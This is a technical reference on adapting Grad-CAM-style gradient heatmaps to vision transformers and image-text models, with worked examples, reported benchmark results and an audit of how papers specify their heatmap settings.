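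The library described in *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch* offers ShapleyCAM, but its general usage example takes the plain output for a class as the target. With that target, ShapleyCAM's second-order term should be zero in a ReLU network.

### Attention and the choice of layer

In a transformer, H can be nonzero even for the plain score, because attention multiplies attention weights by values. Suppose a patch's value would add 8 to the score at an attention weight of 1. At a weight of 0.5, it adds 4. Gradient times activation assigns 4 to the weight and another 4 to the value.

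At the pre-attention tokens, the same activation influences both the attention weight and the value. As a simplified example without softmax, suppose a token is a single number x, with an attention weight of 2x and a value of 3x. Its contribution is their product, 6x², which is 6 at x = 1. The gradient is 12x, so gradient times activation gives 12. The second derivative is also 12, and subtracting half of it gives the correct 6. Real attention weights come from a softmax, so the correction is only approximate in practice.

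The correction cannot help at every layer. At the output of the second-to-last block in a standard class-token model, the next layer normalization cancels any scaling of the patch tokens. If the tokens grow by 1 percent, their gradients shrink by about 1 percent, so HA = −g. The weight becomes

g − ½ (−g) = 1.5g

Rescaling removes the factor of 1.5, so ShapleyCAM produces the same map as Grad-CAM. The element-wise variant remains blank there, as does HiResCAM. This derivation is original to this reference. It assumes a fixed class token and applies to both the plain score and ReST.

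### Results on convolutional networks

Cai tested eight convolutional networks and four sizes of Swin on the full ImageNet validation set, explaining the class that each network predicted. The main measure, ADCC, combines three properties and runs from 0 to 100:

- how much of its confidence the network keeps when the heatmap darkens the unimportant parts of the image
- how similar the heatmap of the darkened image is to the original one
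- how little of the image the heatmap highlights

The table gives the results for four of the convolutional networks. Higher values are better. "Before pooling" refers to the feature map that enters the pooling layer.

| Network | Grad-CAM, before pooling | ShapleyCAM, before pooling | Grad-CAM, last convolution | ShapleyCAM, last convolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.64 | 78.77 | 78.53 | 78.59 |
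| MobileNet-V2 | 76.49 | 76.64 | 75.83 | 75.97 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 80.64 | 80.70 | 77.54 | 76.22 |
| VGG-16 | 78.14 | 78.25 | 43.60 | 76.20 |

Before pooling, ShapleyCAM scored higher on all eight networks, but only by 0.06 to 0.15 points. Gains this small would be expected if nearly all the curvature comes from the softmax. At the last convolution, the gains were similar on all but two networks. One of these, EfficientNet-B0, whose smooth activation functions add curvature after that layer, lost 1.32 points.

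VGG-16 gained 32.6 points, which is hard to explain because the network is piecewise linear after this layer and the element-wise methods barely differed there (48.62 for HiResCAM and 48.66 for ShapleyCAM-H). Cai does not discuss this result, and without an explanation it is weak evidence for using second derivatives.

Switching to the ReST score mattered more than adding second derivatives on another measure, the share of images for which the darkened version raises the network's confidence. On ResNet-18, this share rose from 23.72 percent with the plain score to 33.92 percent with ReST. The paper labels both figures Grad-CAM, but the second matches ShapleyCAM's result in the main comparison, where Grad-CAM with ReST scored 33.77 percent. The second-order term therefore accounts for at most a small part of the increase. ReST maps also highlighted more of the image, which helps on this measure.

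### Results on Swin

The transformer results depend heavily on the layer. The plain score is linear in the tokens from Swin's final layer normalization, so only the softmax can add curvature there. An attention step and an MLP still follow the first normalization of the last block. As a baseline, Cai gave every channel a random weight between −1 and 1. The values are again ADCC scores.

| Model | Grad-CAM, final layer | ShapleyCAM, final layer | Grad-CAM, pre-attention | ShapleyCAM, pre-attention | Random weights, pre-attention |
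|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 75.14 | 75.19 | 28.99 | 40.63 | 46.54 |
| Swin-S | 77.49 | 77.56 | 35.16 | 49.03 | 49.21 |
| Swin-B | 76.05 | 76.12 | 27.44 | 48.44 | 48.24 |
| Swin-L | 74.81 | 74.89 | 34.48 | 42.82 | 48.09 |

At the pre-attention tokens, second derivatives improved Grad-CAM by 8 to 21 points, but ShapleyCAM beat random weights only on Swin-B, by 0.2 points. Some of the improvement may come from broader maps, since the average brightness of the heatmap on Swin-B rose from 12.5 percent with Grad-CAM to 29.4 percent with ShapleyCAM.

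Moving Grad-CAM to the final layer raised its score by 40 to 49 points, far more than using second derivatives did. Choosing a suitable layer is therefore the better fix for Swin, and it needs no extra backward pass.

Methods that set negative products of weight and activation to zero before adding the channels beat random weights at the pre-attention tokens. The first-order version scored between 65.5 and 69.2, and the second-order version between 65.7 and 68.8. Cai distrusts these results because such methods tend to highlight the main objects whatever the target class is. In the photograph of the cat and the boxer, they still highlighted the animals when the target class was "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid that ResNet-18 ranked as the least likely class. Grad-CAM and ShapleyCAM highlighted essentially nothing for that class.

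Cai did not test a plain vision transformer with a class token, and nobody else appears to have published such a test. The Swin results are a poor substitute because attention in the last block depends on the patches differently. In Swin, the queries, keys and values that affect the score all come from patch tokens, so attention multiplies three quantities that depend on the patches. In a class-token model, the relevant query comes from the class token. If that token stays fixed, only the keys and values depend on the patches, which suits a quadratic formula better.

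### Products of more than two factors

The second-order formula is exact for a product of two factors, but for longer products it can be worse than no correction. The table gives the share of each factor when the product is 12.

| Number of factors | Shapley value | Gradient × activation | Second-order formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | −6 |

The correction removes all the credit with three factors and reverses its sign with four. A transformer score is not a simple product, so errors this large may not occur, but they illustrate Cai's own suggestion that polynomials may approximate self-attention poorly.

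Second derivatives can also miss interactions altogether. If y is the larger of p = 3 and q = 2, the Shapley values are 2 and 1, because q would still provide 2 if p were absent. The gradient assigns all 3 to p. H is zero, so ShapleyCAM does the same. Redundant evidence in several patches can cause the same problem.

Approximations tend to get worse with more layers between the activations and the score. *Towards Better Explanations* (Jung, 2021) measured this for LIFT-CAM, a convolutional method that estimates channels' Shapley values without the Hessian. The cosine similarity between its weights and sampled Shapley values was 0.980 at the last convolutional layer, 0.924 one layer earlier and 0.879 two layers earlier, where 1 means the same direction.

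### What it means to remove a patch

ShapleyCAM represents an absent patch by a vector of zeros, but a zero token still takes part in attention and can receive more of it than the original patch did. Suppose the class token attends to only two patches, with pre-softmax scores of 2 and −3, ignoring a constant shared by all tokens. The second patch gets 0.7 percent of the attention. Setting its pre-attention token to zero raises its score to 0 and its share to 12 percent.

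The layer normalization's arbitrary shift also moves the zero point, so two networks that compute the same function can define different Shapley games.

Methods that rerun the model can remove inputs in a different way. *Explaining a Vision Transformer*, a tutorial for the Shapley value library shapiq, also treats patches as players, but it masks them and observes the predicted class. This avoids the local approximation, although the result still depends on how the program masks a patch.

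### Averaging the corrected weights

Averaging can undo the benefit of the second-order formula even when the formula is exact. Suppose three patches have activations (2, 0, 2) in channel 1 and (0, 3, 0) in channel 2. The score is channel 1's activation at patch 1 times channel 2's activation at patch 2, which is 6, so patch 3 has no influence on it.

The element-wise variant assigns the three patches values of 3, 3 and 0, which are their exact Shapley values. Standard ShapleyCAM averages the weights first, giving 0.5 for channel 1 and 1/3 for channel 2. All three patches then get a value of 1, so the irrelevant patch is as bright as the two that produce the score.

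## Gradient weights on attention maps and in image-text models

The methods so far weight the channels of token vectors, while another family of adaptations uses the attention weights as the feature map. In each head, the class token's attention weights for the 196 patches form a 14 by 14 grid, so the 12 heads of a ViT-B/16 block provide 12 grids that can replace convolutional channels. Attention weights are never negative, which removes one of the problems with token vectors.

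### Attention heads as channels

Let aₕ(i) be the attention weight that the class token gives to patch i in head h of the last block. The gradient of the class score with respect to this weight is sₕ(i), which measures how well the patch's value vector matches the class. Grad-CAM's formula then becomes

M(i) = ReLU( Σₕ αₕ aₕ(i) ), where αₕ = (1/N) Σᵢ sₕ(i)

Each head gets one weight, the average of its gradients over the patches. The alternative is to multiply every attention weight by its own gradient:

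M(i) = ReLU( Σₕ sₕ(i) aₕ(i) )

Wall and colleagues found that several papers call this second calculation Grad-CAM, although it has no averaged channel weights. Before ReLU, it gives a first-order estimate of what patch i adds to the class score through the heads. The per-head average keeps each patch's attention but loses its individual match with the class. In patch-mean weighting of the pre-attention tokens, the value path keeps that match but loses the attention.

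The earlier example with three patches and one head shows the difference. The class token's attention weight on itself is 0.20, and its match is 1.

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Match (gradient) | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Attention × head average | 1.40 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Attention × own gradient | 0.70 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Fall in score if attention skips the patch | 0.117 | −0.094 | 0.041 |

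The head average is 2, so the first map is the attention map doubled. It makes patch 2 nine times as bright as patch 3, although patch 2 adds nothing to the score. The element-wise product gives the correct contributions.

The last row assumes that the softmax redistributes the skipped patch's attention among the other tokens in proportion to their existing attention, and that the later layers are linear. The score then falls by a(i)(s(i) − s̄)/(1 − a(i)), where s̄ is the attention-weighted mean match, 0.95 here. Patch 1 contributes 0.70, but skipping it lowers the score by only 0.117 because its attention moves to tokens that match the class almost as well on average. Skipping patch 2 raises the score. Even in a single head, then, a patch's contribution is not the same as the effect of removing it.

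When gradients are averaged over each head, the maps for all classes combine the same 12 attention grids, one per head, and differ only in the weights. Suppose one head attends equally to a cat and a dog, with gradients of 2 and −2 for the class "cat". The average is zero, so the head has no weight in the map. Multiplying attention by gradient element by element would instead mark the cat as evidence for the class and the dog as evidence against it.

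Both versions also depend on where the network stores a bias. The attention weights in a head sum to one, so a constant vector added to every value passes through attention unchanged. Moving the value projection's bias into the next projection therefore leaves every class score the same but shifts all the matches in a head by the same number. If the shift in the example is −3, the matches become −2, −3 and 2. Their average is −1, so the averaged map is blank after ReLU. The element-wise products become −1.4, −0.27 and 0.02, so only patch 3 stays visible, even though the effects of skipping a patch do not change.

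### The baseline of Chefer and colleagues

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) presented an influential early version of per-head averaging. Its method traces the class score back through the network, assigns relevance to every attention entry, and multiplies that relevance by the entry's gradient. The paper compared this method with several others, including Grad-CAM.

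For Grad-CAM, they used the class token's row of the last block's attention maps, left out the token's attention to itself, and treated the heads as channels. They chose attention maps because only the class token has a gradient at the last block's output, and they called this the best way they had found to apply Grad-CAM.

They tested the methods on a pretrained ViT-Base with the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They masked pixels in order of importance, starting with the brightest in the heatmap in one test and the darkest in another. The score is the area under the accuracy curve as the masked share rises from 10 to 90 percent. They also compared the heatmaps with object outlines in 4,276 images. The table gives results as percentages, and the masking results are for maps of the predicted class.

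| Test | Grad-CAM on heads | Raw attention | Chefer and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkest first (higher is better) | 41.52 | 45.55 | 54.16 |
| Brightest first (lower is better) | 34.06 | 23.99 | 17.03 |
| Pixel accuracy | 64.44 | 67.84 | 79.70 |
| Mean average precision | 71.60 | 80.24 | 86.03 |
| Mean overlap with the object | 40.82 | 46.37 | 61.95 |

Raw attention, which uses the same layer without gradients, beat Grad-CAM on all five measures, but it gives the same map for every class. Of the baselines that Chefer and colleagues compared on photographs with two objects, only Grad-CAM produced different maps for the two classes, though they did not find its maps convincing. On film reviews, Grad-CAM often highlighted words that supported the opposite sentiment. A head average with the wrong sign could cause this.

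The choice of layer can't explain the whole result. A reduced version of their own method used only the last block and still scored 52.43 with the darkest pixels first and 18.01 with the brightest first. It multiplied each entry's relevance by that entry's gradient, so it differed from Grad-CAM both in skipping the average and in replacing attention with relevance. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two changes.

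These scores also give little information about Grad-CAM on patch tokens. *LeGrad* tested both versions on a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet. It calls the per-head version AttentionCAM and the token version Grad-CAM, which it describes as applied at layer 8.

| Method | Darkest first (higher is better) | Brightest first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| AttentionCAM | 41.53 | 33.54 |
| Grad-CAM on tokens | 43.17 | 26.89 |
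| Raw attention | 45.55 | 24.01 |
| CheferCAM | 54.68 | 17.30 |

AttentionCAM averages gradients over the whole attention map, but in the last block only the class token's row has nonzero gradients. This makes it almost the same method as Chefer and colleagues' baseline, with similar scores. The token version did better on both tests. CheferCAM, a later method from Chefer's group, weights the attention entries by their gradients and combines the layers by matrix multiplication. Its high scores show that gradients on attention can work well in another form, though part of its advantage may come from using all layers.

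### Cross-attention and one map per word

Attention-based maps are especially common in models that process images and text together. *Align before Fuse* (Li, Selvaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced one such model, ALBEF. Ramprasaath Selvaraju was also the first author of the original Grad-CAM paper.

ALBEF encodes the image with a ViT-B/16 and the text with a separate transformer. A third transformer, with six layers, combines them through cross-attention, in which the text tokens supply the queries and the image patches supply the keys and values. Each text token therefore has its own row of attention over the image. The model computes a matching score from the text's class token to predict whether the image and the text belong together.

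To make a heatmap, Li and colleagues take the gradient of the matching score with respect to the cross-attention maps in the third layer. Each word's row gives a separate heatmap. If a model computes its score from the last layer's class token, its final cross-attention step can't give these per-word heatmaps, because the other words no longer affect the score after that step. The main text gives no formula for combining attention and gradients, so it is unclear from that text whether the method averages gradients per head.

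When each word has its own map, it is unclear which map should represent a phrase. *Multi-Grained Vision Language Pre-Training* (2021), which introduced a related model called X-VLM, shows only the map of the subject word, such as "dog" for "brown dog". That map can highlight the right dog, but it omits what the attention for "brown" contributed to the match.

In an image classifier, a Grad-CAM heatmap shows which regions raised the score of one class from a fixed list. In ALBEF, it instead shows which regions match text supplied by the user. Such a heatmap can be useful without explaining any decision, and Li and colleagues used it to find objects.

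Their test used RefCOCO+, a collection of photographs with short descriptions of particular objects. They fine-tuned ALBEF on the images and descriptions without labels for the objects' locations. A separate detector proposed boxes, which they ranked using the heatmap. The top-ranked box was correct in 58.46 percent of validation cases, compared with 34.29 percent for the best earlier method in the comparison. A version that used self-attention from the image encoder's last layer and gradients from a simpler similarity score reached 51.58 percent.

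Li and colleagues say the third layer specializes in grounding, or linking words to places. Choosing a layer for this reason helps localization, but it does not show that the matching score depends most on that layer. They also report that heatmaps for question answering agree closely with where people would look, but this agreement does not measure faithfulness. Wall and colleagues make a related distinction for systems that use Grad-CAM maps to mask patches or start a segmentation. In these systems the map is an input to another procedure, which changes what it can be evidence for.

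### Grad-ECLIP

CLIP (contrastive language-image pre-training) uses separate encoders to turn the image and the text into vectors, with no cross-attention between them. The matching score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives a heatmap for this score from the last attention step of the image encoder.

They start from the output of attention at the class token, which is the attention-weighted sum of the patches' value vectors (plus the class token's own). They approximate the matching score S as a weighted sum of this output's channels. The weight that reproduces the local slope of the score is the gradient

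w(k) = ∂S/∂o(k)

where o(k) is channel k of the attention output. Replacing o(k) with the sum over patches and regrouping the terms gives each patch a value:

M(i) = ReLU( Σₖ w(k) λ(i) v(i,k) )

Here v(i,k) is channel k of patch i's value vector, and λ(i) is a spatial weight. As in class-token weighting, the channel weights come from the class token and are the same for all patches. Grad-ECLIP applies them to the value vectors, which attention adds together, while class-token weighting applies them to patch tokens, in which the channels may have a different role.

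If λ(i) is the attention weight in each head, the formula equals the element-wise product of attention and gradient, summed over the heads, Σₕ aₕ(i) sₕ(i). Zhao and colleagues found softmax attention too sparse for this purpose because a few patches received nearly all of it. They replaced it with a "loosened" weight, computed by taking the dot products of the class token's query with the patches' keys and rescaling them to run from 0 to 1. They also treated all the heads as one, so each patch has a single spatial weight.

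In the three-patch example, attention weights of 0.70, 0.09 and 0.01 become spatial weights of 1, 0.52 and 0. Patch 2's weight rises from 13 percent of patch 1's to 52 percent. Patch 3 gets zero despite its strong match, because the lowest dot product always maps to zero. The loosened map therefore no longer breaks the attention output down into contributions.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet by removing and restoring pixels, 0.5 percent of the image at a time, over 100 steps. Grad-ECLIP had the best combined result. A version with every λ(i) set to 1 did slightly worse but still beat the other methods, including Grad-CAM. This version ranks patches by how well their values match the text, regardless of attention. Its result suggests that losing the attention factor may do less harm in practice than the three-patch example implies.

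The Grad-CAM baseline in this comparison used the output of the second-to-last block. Its maps highlighted unrelated points, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the features of vision transformer layers are unsuitable for such methods. The choice of layer may instead explain the poor maps, because a patch's own gradients contribute nothing to its brightness at that layer. The comparison did not include Grad-CAM at the pre-attention tokens of the last block, where the value path of patch-mean weighting ranks patches much as Grad-ECLIP does with λ(i) = 1.

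Grad-ECLIP's maps change with the text. For one photograph, "holding" highlighted the area around a person's hands and "standing" highlighted the legs, along with some sticks in the snow. The method also produces word maps by applying the same formula to the text encoder, using the last eight layers instead of one. Grad-ECLIP does not apply directly to ALBEF, because the derivation assumes a roughly linear path from the last attention output to the final vector.

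### LeGrad

*LeGrad*, which appeared at the ICCV conference in 2025, drops the attention weights and uses only their gradients. It also combines all layers. For each layer l, the method averages the output tokens and passes the average through the model's classifier, or compares it with a text vector, to obtain a score for that layer. It then computes the gradient Gₗₕ(j,i) of this score with respect to the attention that token j gives to patch i in head h. With L layers, H heads and N + 1 tokens, the map is

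M(i) = (1/L) Σₗ [ 1/(H(N+1)) Σₕ Σⱼ max(0, Gₗₕ(j,i)) ]

The method sets negative gradients to zero before averaging. A patch is bright if giving it more attention would raise the layer scores, however much attention it receives now. In the three-patch example, the class token's row alone would make patch 3 five times as bright as patch 1. The map describes how evidence builds up through the network more than how the final score arose, because the scores at intermediate layers are not the model's output.

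Despite these reservations, LeGrad did much better than either form of Grad-CAM in masking tests run by its own team. The table shows results for maps of the correct class on four sizes of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. Each figure is the area under the curve when the pixels darkest on the map are masked first, minus the area when the brightest are masked first. Higher is better, and a random order would give about zero.

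| Model | Grad-CAM on tokens | AttentionCAM | LeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 22.4 | 5.6 | 38.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | 24.4 | 14.8 | 39.3 |
| ViT-H/14 | 4.6 | 15.1 | 43.5 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | −15.3 | 15.5 | 44.4 |

The token version of Grad-CAM did better than AttentionCAM on the two smaller models and worse on the two larger ones. On the largest model, masking the darkest regions of the Grad-CAM map hurt performance more than masking the brightest. Which version does better therefore depends on the model, and probably on the layer as well.

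One of the Grad-CAM figures may be unreliable. On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM's result falls from 22.4 to −4.5 when the map is computed for the predicted class instead of the correct one, although the two are the same whenever the model is right. LeGrad's result changes by only about 3 points, and the paper does not discuss the discrepancy.

On all four models, switching between the predicted and the correct class changed AttentionCAM's areas by at most 0.16 points, while LeGrad's changed by 0.75 to 2.05 points. This fits the idea that per-head averages allow only small differences between classes.

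The localization gap was even larger. On OpenImagesV7, which has labelled points for thousands of object classes, LeGrad scored 48.38 on ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM 8.72 and AttentionCAM 5.87. This test counts everything above half of the maximum brightness as object, which lowers the scores of maps with a few very bright patches. Raw attention scored only 0.94 on this test. On ImageNet images with object outlines, the methods were also compared by average precision, which needs no fixed threshold. Raw attention scored 76.05, above Grad-CAM's 70.30 and below LeGrad's 82.49. Some of the fivefold gap between LeGrad and Grad-CAM on OpenImagesV7 may therefore come from how brightness is spread in their maps.

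Combining layers helped LeGrad but hardly helped Grad-CAM. Averaging token-based Grad-CAM maps over all layers raised the OpenImages score from 8.72 to 9.51 and barely changed the masking results. The team suggests that activations have different ranges in different layers, so some layers dominate the average. On ViT-L/14, LeGrad without the other layers or clipping scored 47.81 when the darkest pixels were masked first and 20.80 when the brightest were, only a little better than Grad-CAM's 47.08 and 22.68. The full method reached 54.48 and 15.23. On ViT-H/14, even the reduced version was far ahead of Grad-CAM.

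### Discarding or keeping negative contributions

LeGrad's results support setting negative gradients to zero. On ViT-L/14 with all layers included, doing so raised the darkest-first score from 52.01 to 54.48 and lowered the brightest-first score from 16.80 to 15.23. However, Su and Luo (2026) argue in *What Helps—and What Hurts* that earlier methods lose useful information by discarding evidence against a class, and they propose BiCAM, which keeps it.

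BiCAM multiplies each patch's match with the class by its attention from the class token, then adds up the heads and the last eight of 12 layers:

M(i) = Σₗ Σₕ ãₗₕ(i) sₗₕ(i)

The formula has no ReLU. The symbol ã is attention softened by dividing the attention scores by 2 before softmax, which reduces a 70-fold difference between two patches to about 8.4-fold. For a single layer without this softening, the formula is the element-wise product of attention and gradient.

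Su and Luo compared BiCAM with AGCAM, an earlier method that combines attention heads with class gradients and shows only positive contributions. They masked the 196 patches of each image one at a time and defined faithfulness as the area when the least important patches are masked first minus the area when the most important are masked first. The results below are for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet.

| Method | Least important first (higher is better) | Most important first (lower is better) | Faithfulness |
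|---|---|---|---|
| AGCAM | 0.5298 | 0.1607 | 0.3691 |
| BiCAM | 0.5478 | 0.1654 | 0.3824 |

BiCAM's lead comes entirely from the test that removes the least important patches first. AGCAM was slightly better at finding the most important ones. Keeping negative values could explain this pattern, because a signed map can put patches that oppose the class first in the removal order. But the two methods also differ in other ways, and Su and Luo did not test BiCAM with its negative values set to zero. On VOC and COCO images with several objects, BiCAM did better in both removal orders.

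Signed maps also complicate localization scores. Su and Luo rescaled each ImageNet map to run from 0 to 1 and counted values above 0.5 as object. If a map originally runs from −1 to 0.5, that cutoff corresponds to −0.25, so patches with values between −0.25 and 0 are included in the object even though they count against the class. BiCAM covered 93 percent of the labelled area on average, compared with 63 percent for AGCAM, but its precision was 59 percent, compared with 83 percent for AGCAM. Su and Luo attribute the lower precision to the signed values.

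Localization and faithfulness can conflict, and BiCAM uses the settings that localized best. On VOC, dividing the attention scores by 2 gave the best overlap with objects, 0.370, and a faithfulness of 0.463. Dividing by 3 lowered the overlap to 0.206 but raised faithfulness to 0.490. Using all 12 layers instead of eight also reduced overlap and raised faithfulness.

As with Grad-ECLIP, softening attention did not reduce faithfulness. One possible reason, suggested by the effects of skipping patches in the three-patch example, is that attention moves to the remaining patches when one is masked, so patches with little attention at first can matter later in the test. No experiment in either paper isolates this effect.

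Su and Luo define a negative value as a local direction that lowers the class score, and they do not claim that removing the patch would raise it. The sign, which the maps show as red or blue, is also ambiguous. Moving the value bias can turn patch 1 in the three-patch example from 0.70 to −1.4 without changing any class score. BiCAM has the same ambiguity because it does not correct for the bias.

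The signs may still be useful. Su and Luo divide the total of a map's positive values by the total of its negative values and report that this ratio rises when someone alters an image to deceive the classifier. The change in the ratio distinguished altered images from clean ones with an area under the detection curve of 0.76 to 0.84, depending on the attack; chance is 0.5. But measuring the change requires the clean version of the same image, which a user who receives a suspicious image would not normally have.

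## What published papers mean by Grad-CAM on a vision transformer

Researchers use the name Grad-CAM for patch-mean weighting, per-head averages and element-wise products of attention and gradient, although these can produce very different heatmaps for the same prediction. Readers therefore need to know which calculation produced a published figure. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, a preprint from August 2026, Wall and colleagues checked how often authors report this.

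### How the audit worked

Wall and colleagues searched Google Scholar on April 17, 2026, for papers from 2021 onward that mentioned both Grad-CAM and vision transformers. They kept papers from the open-access repository of the Computer Vision Foundation (CVF), which covers major computer vision conferences; the proceedings of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS; and the journal IEEE Access. This left about 550 candidates, which the team screened by hand because many papers mention both terms without applying Grad-CAM to a vision transformer. The final corpus had 175 papers, including a few from other venues that introduced an adaptation that a surveyed paper relied on.

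The team read all 175 papers and coded each one for venue, year, task, architecture, the role of Grad-CAM, the Grad-CAM work it cited, the method it built on and the level of detail. They counted relatives such as Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM and Score-CAM as Grad-CAM, but not the original CAM. They counted Swin, CLIP and hybrids with convolutional layers as vision transformers.

Only 10 of the 175 papers used hybrid models, which may still contain an ordinary convolutional feature map. The other 165 used purely token-based models, where Grad-CAM needs a substitute for that map. Classification or segmentation was the task in 121 papers, and the other 54 covered image-text models.

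### What the authors cited

| Basis for using Grad-CAM | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only methods designed for convolutional networks | 101 | 58% |
| Own justification, or an earlier adaptation that the authors followed | 26 | 15% |
| An earlier adaptation, without stating that they used it | 18 | 10% |
| Only the pytorch-grad-cam repository | 17 | 10% |
| No work on Grad-CAM | 13 | 7% |

The heatmaps in the first group may be correct, but the original formula uses a convolutional feature map, so a reader cannot tell from the citation what replaced it. Citing pytorch-grad-cam narrows the options but still leaves the choice of layer unclear, because the library's README and tutorial recommend different layers for the same kind of model.

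Of the 26 papers in the second group, 13 introduced an adaptation or described one in enough detail to count as distinct. The other 13 followed one of these. Eight followed ALBEF and three followed the baseline of Chefer and colleagues. One followed CLIP-ES, a segmentation method, and one followed Plug-and-Play VQA, which answers questions about images. No other surveyed paper adopted the remaining nine adaptations, so researchers have not settled on a standard version. The audit's coding table lists two papers for Plug-and-Play VQA, which would make 14 followers, but this doesn't change that conclusion.

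The heatmaps were only illustrations in 135 papers (77 percent). In 23 (13 percent), they were part of a larger method, for example to mask patches or start a segmentation. The remaining 17 (10 percent) used Grad-CAM for quantitative analysis.

Missing details cause different problems depending on how a paper uses the heatmap. When the heatmap is the starting point for a segmentation, the segmentation's accuracy at least shows whether the map was useful, but a heatmap used as an illustration has no comparable check. In a quantitative comparison, the version of Grad-CAM can determine the outcome. In *LeGrad*'s masking tests, for example, the token version did better than the attention version on some models and worse on others.

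### Thirteen adaptations

Six of the 13 distinct adaptations use token features and seven use attention maps. Few of them use the gradients the way the original Grad-CAM procedure does.

| Feature map | Use of the gradients | Adaptations |
|---|---|---|
| Token features | Averaged over positions, giving one weight per channel | 4 |
| Token features | Averaged over channels, giving one weight per token | 1 |
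| Token features | Multiplied by the features element by element | 1 |
| Attention maps | Multiplied by the attention weights element by element | 5 |
| Attention maps | Heads treated as channels, or no exact formula given | 2 |

Wall and colleagues selected these papers for their detail, but five of them don't identify the exact tensor. A sixth, which scores the tokens of a video model, refers only to "MLP feature activations", which could mean the MLP output before or after the residual addition.

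The target score also varies between papers. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), who introduced CLIP-ES in *CLIP is also an Efficient Segmenter*, use the class probability after softmax, so competing classes affect the channel weights. They also tried two ways of forming the image vector from which CLIP computes its score. With the feature map taken from the same layer, averaging the patch tokens gave more complete object regions than using the class token, which gave sharper ones.

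An imprecise target can make the sign ambiguous. *Emergent Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation from Off-the-shelf Vision-Language Models* (Luo, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2024) keeps the attention entries with positive gradients. Wall and colleagues give the formula with the gradient of a matching loss. A loss normally falls as the match improves, so read literally, the formula would keep the entries where more attention makes the match worse. The intended sign is probably the opposite, but a reader repeating the calculation has to guess.

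### Six tensors and 144 maps

Wall and colleagues organize the choices around the six tensors introduced earlier. The table below adds whether the patches in block 12 of ViT-B/16 have a gradient when the classifier uses only the class token.

| Tensor | Shape | What it represents | Gradient at patches in block 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-attention tokens | 197 × 768 | Features that attention is about to use | Nonzero |
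| Attention weights | 12 × 197 × 197 | How much each token draws on every other | Nonzero only in the class token's row |
| Head outputs | 12 × 197 × 64 | Information each token has gathered | Zero |
| Output of the second normalization | 197 × 768 | Features after attention, normalized | Zero |
| MLP output | 197 × 768 | The change that the MLP makes to a token | Zero |
| Block output | 197 × 768 | Features passed to the next block | Zero |

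Each of the 12 blocks has six tensors to choose from, and each tensor can be weighted by the patch mean or the class token, which gives 6 × 12 × 2 = 144 maps. At least four of these are blank by construction, because patch-mean weighting fails for the last four tensors in block 12.

Further choices raise the total. The attention weights and head outputs have 12 heads each, and a program can add the heads before or after the final ReLU. Suppose two heads give patch A the values 3 and −2 and patch B the values 2 and 0. Adding first gives 1 for A and 2 for B. Applying ReLU first gives 3 for A and 2 for B, which reverses the order of the patches. This option adds 48 maps, for a total of 192. Allowing either the class score or the class probability as the target doubles that to 384.

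Naming the tensor may still not be enough to define the map. In the audit's general formula for attention weights, the columns of the attention table serve as channels and each patch receives the value of its own row, so a patch is bright if it attends to tokens that matter for the class. Chefer and colleagues use the class token's row instead, so a patch is bright if the class token attends to it. If the class token attends mainly to a dog's head, Chefer and colleagues' map marks the head, while the audit's map marks any patches that also attend to the head, wherever they are.

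These totals are numbers of procedures, many of which may produce similar heatmaps. How much the choice of procedure matters for a given model has to be tested.

### One photograph, many heatmaps

The terrier photograph mentioned earlier shows how large the differences can be. A ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet classified it correctly, and Wall and colleagues explained that prediction using all six tensors in each of the 12 blocks, with both weightings. They also included the class token's raw attention for comparison.

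Some maps highlighted the dog, while others highlighted its surroundings, looked almost inverted, or were nearly blank. All of them were for the same prediction, so an author could have used one map to argue that the classifier recognized the dog and another to argue that it relied on the background.

Applying Grad-CAM to an image-text model also involves choosing a word. For the caption "A dog on a white bed", Wall and colleagues drew a separate map for every word in every cross-attention layer of BLIP, a model that matches images with text. The highlighted regions changed with the word and the layer. Maps from intermediate layers tended to be more concentrated, while those from later layers became diffuse or vanished for ordinary words.

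### Choosing the most convincing map

With so many options, an author can try several settings and publish the map that looks best, even without intending to mislead. Because a scattered map looks like a bug, an author may keep adjusting the settings until the map falls on the object, then stop because the code seems to work.

Choosing which map to show can make weak evidence look strong. If the brightest patch of a map has a 20 percent chance of falling on the object by luck, the chance that this happens in at least one of ten independent maps is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. Real maps of the same image are related, so the actual figure would differ, but a reader who sees only the chosen map can't correct for the others.

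Quality scores may not reveal such selection. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) studies the same problem for counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to change to alter a model's decision. There, too, authors can choose among many acceptable procedures without fully disclosing their choice. Selective reporting doesn't necessarily lower the usual quality scores and can even raise them, and random variation between runs often affects them more than selection does. The paper therefore recommends reducing undisclosed choices and checking whether the reported explanations follow the stated procedure.

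Such a check should be easier for Grad-CAM, which normally involves no random search. Anyone with the model, the image and the full settings can recompute the heatmap. Without the settings, they can't tell whether a mismatch comes from an error, a different layer or a different method.

### What authors need to state

Wall and colleagues recommend that authors report the details below. The last column fills them in for the ViT-B/16 recipe in the pytorch-grad-cam README.

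| Detail | What to specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor | Which activations or attention weights serve as the feature map | Pre-attention tokens |
| Layer | Which block they come from | Block 12 of 12 |
| Target score | Which output, and whether before or after softmax | Score of the chosen class, before softmax |
| Class token | Whether it is dropped, averaged in or used for the weights | Dropped |
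| Averaging axis | Patches, channels, heads, words or none | The 196 patches |
| Head aggregation | How and when the heads are combined | Not applicable |
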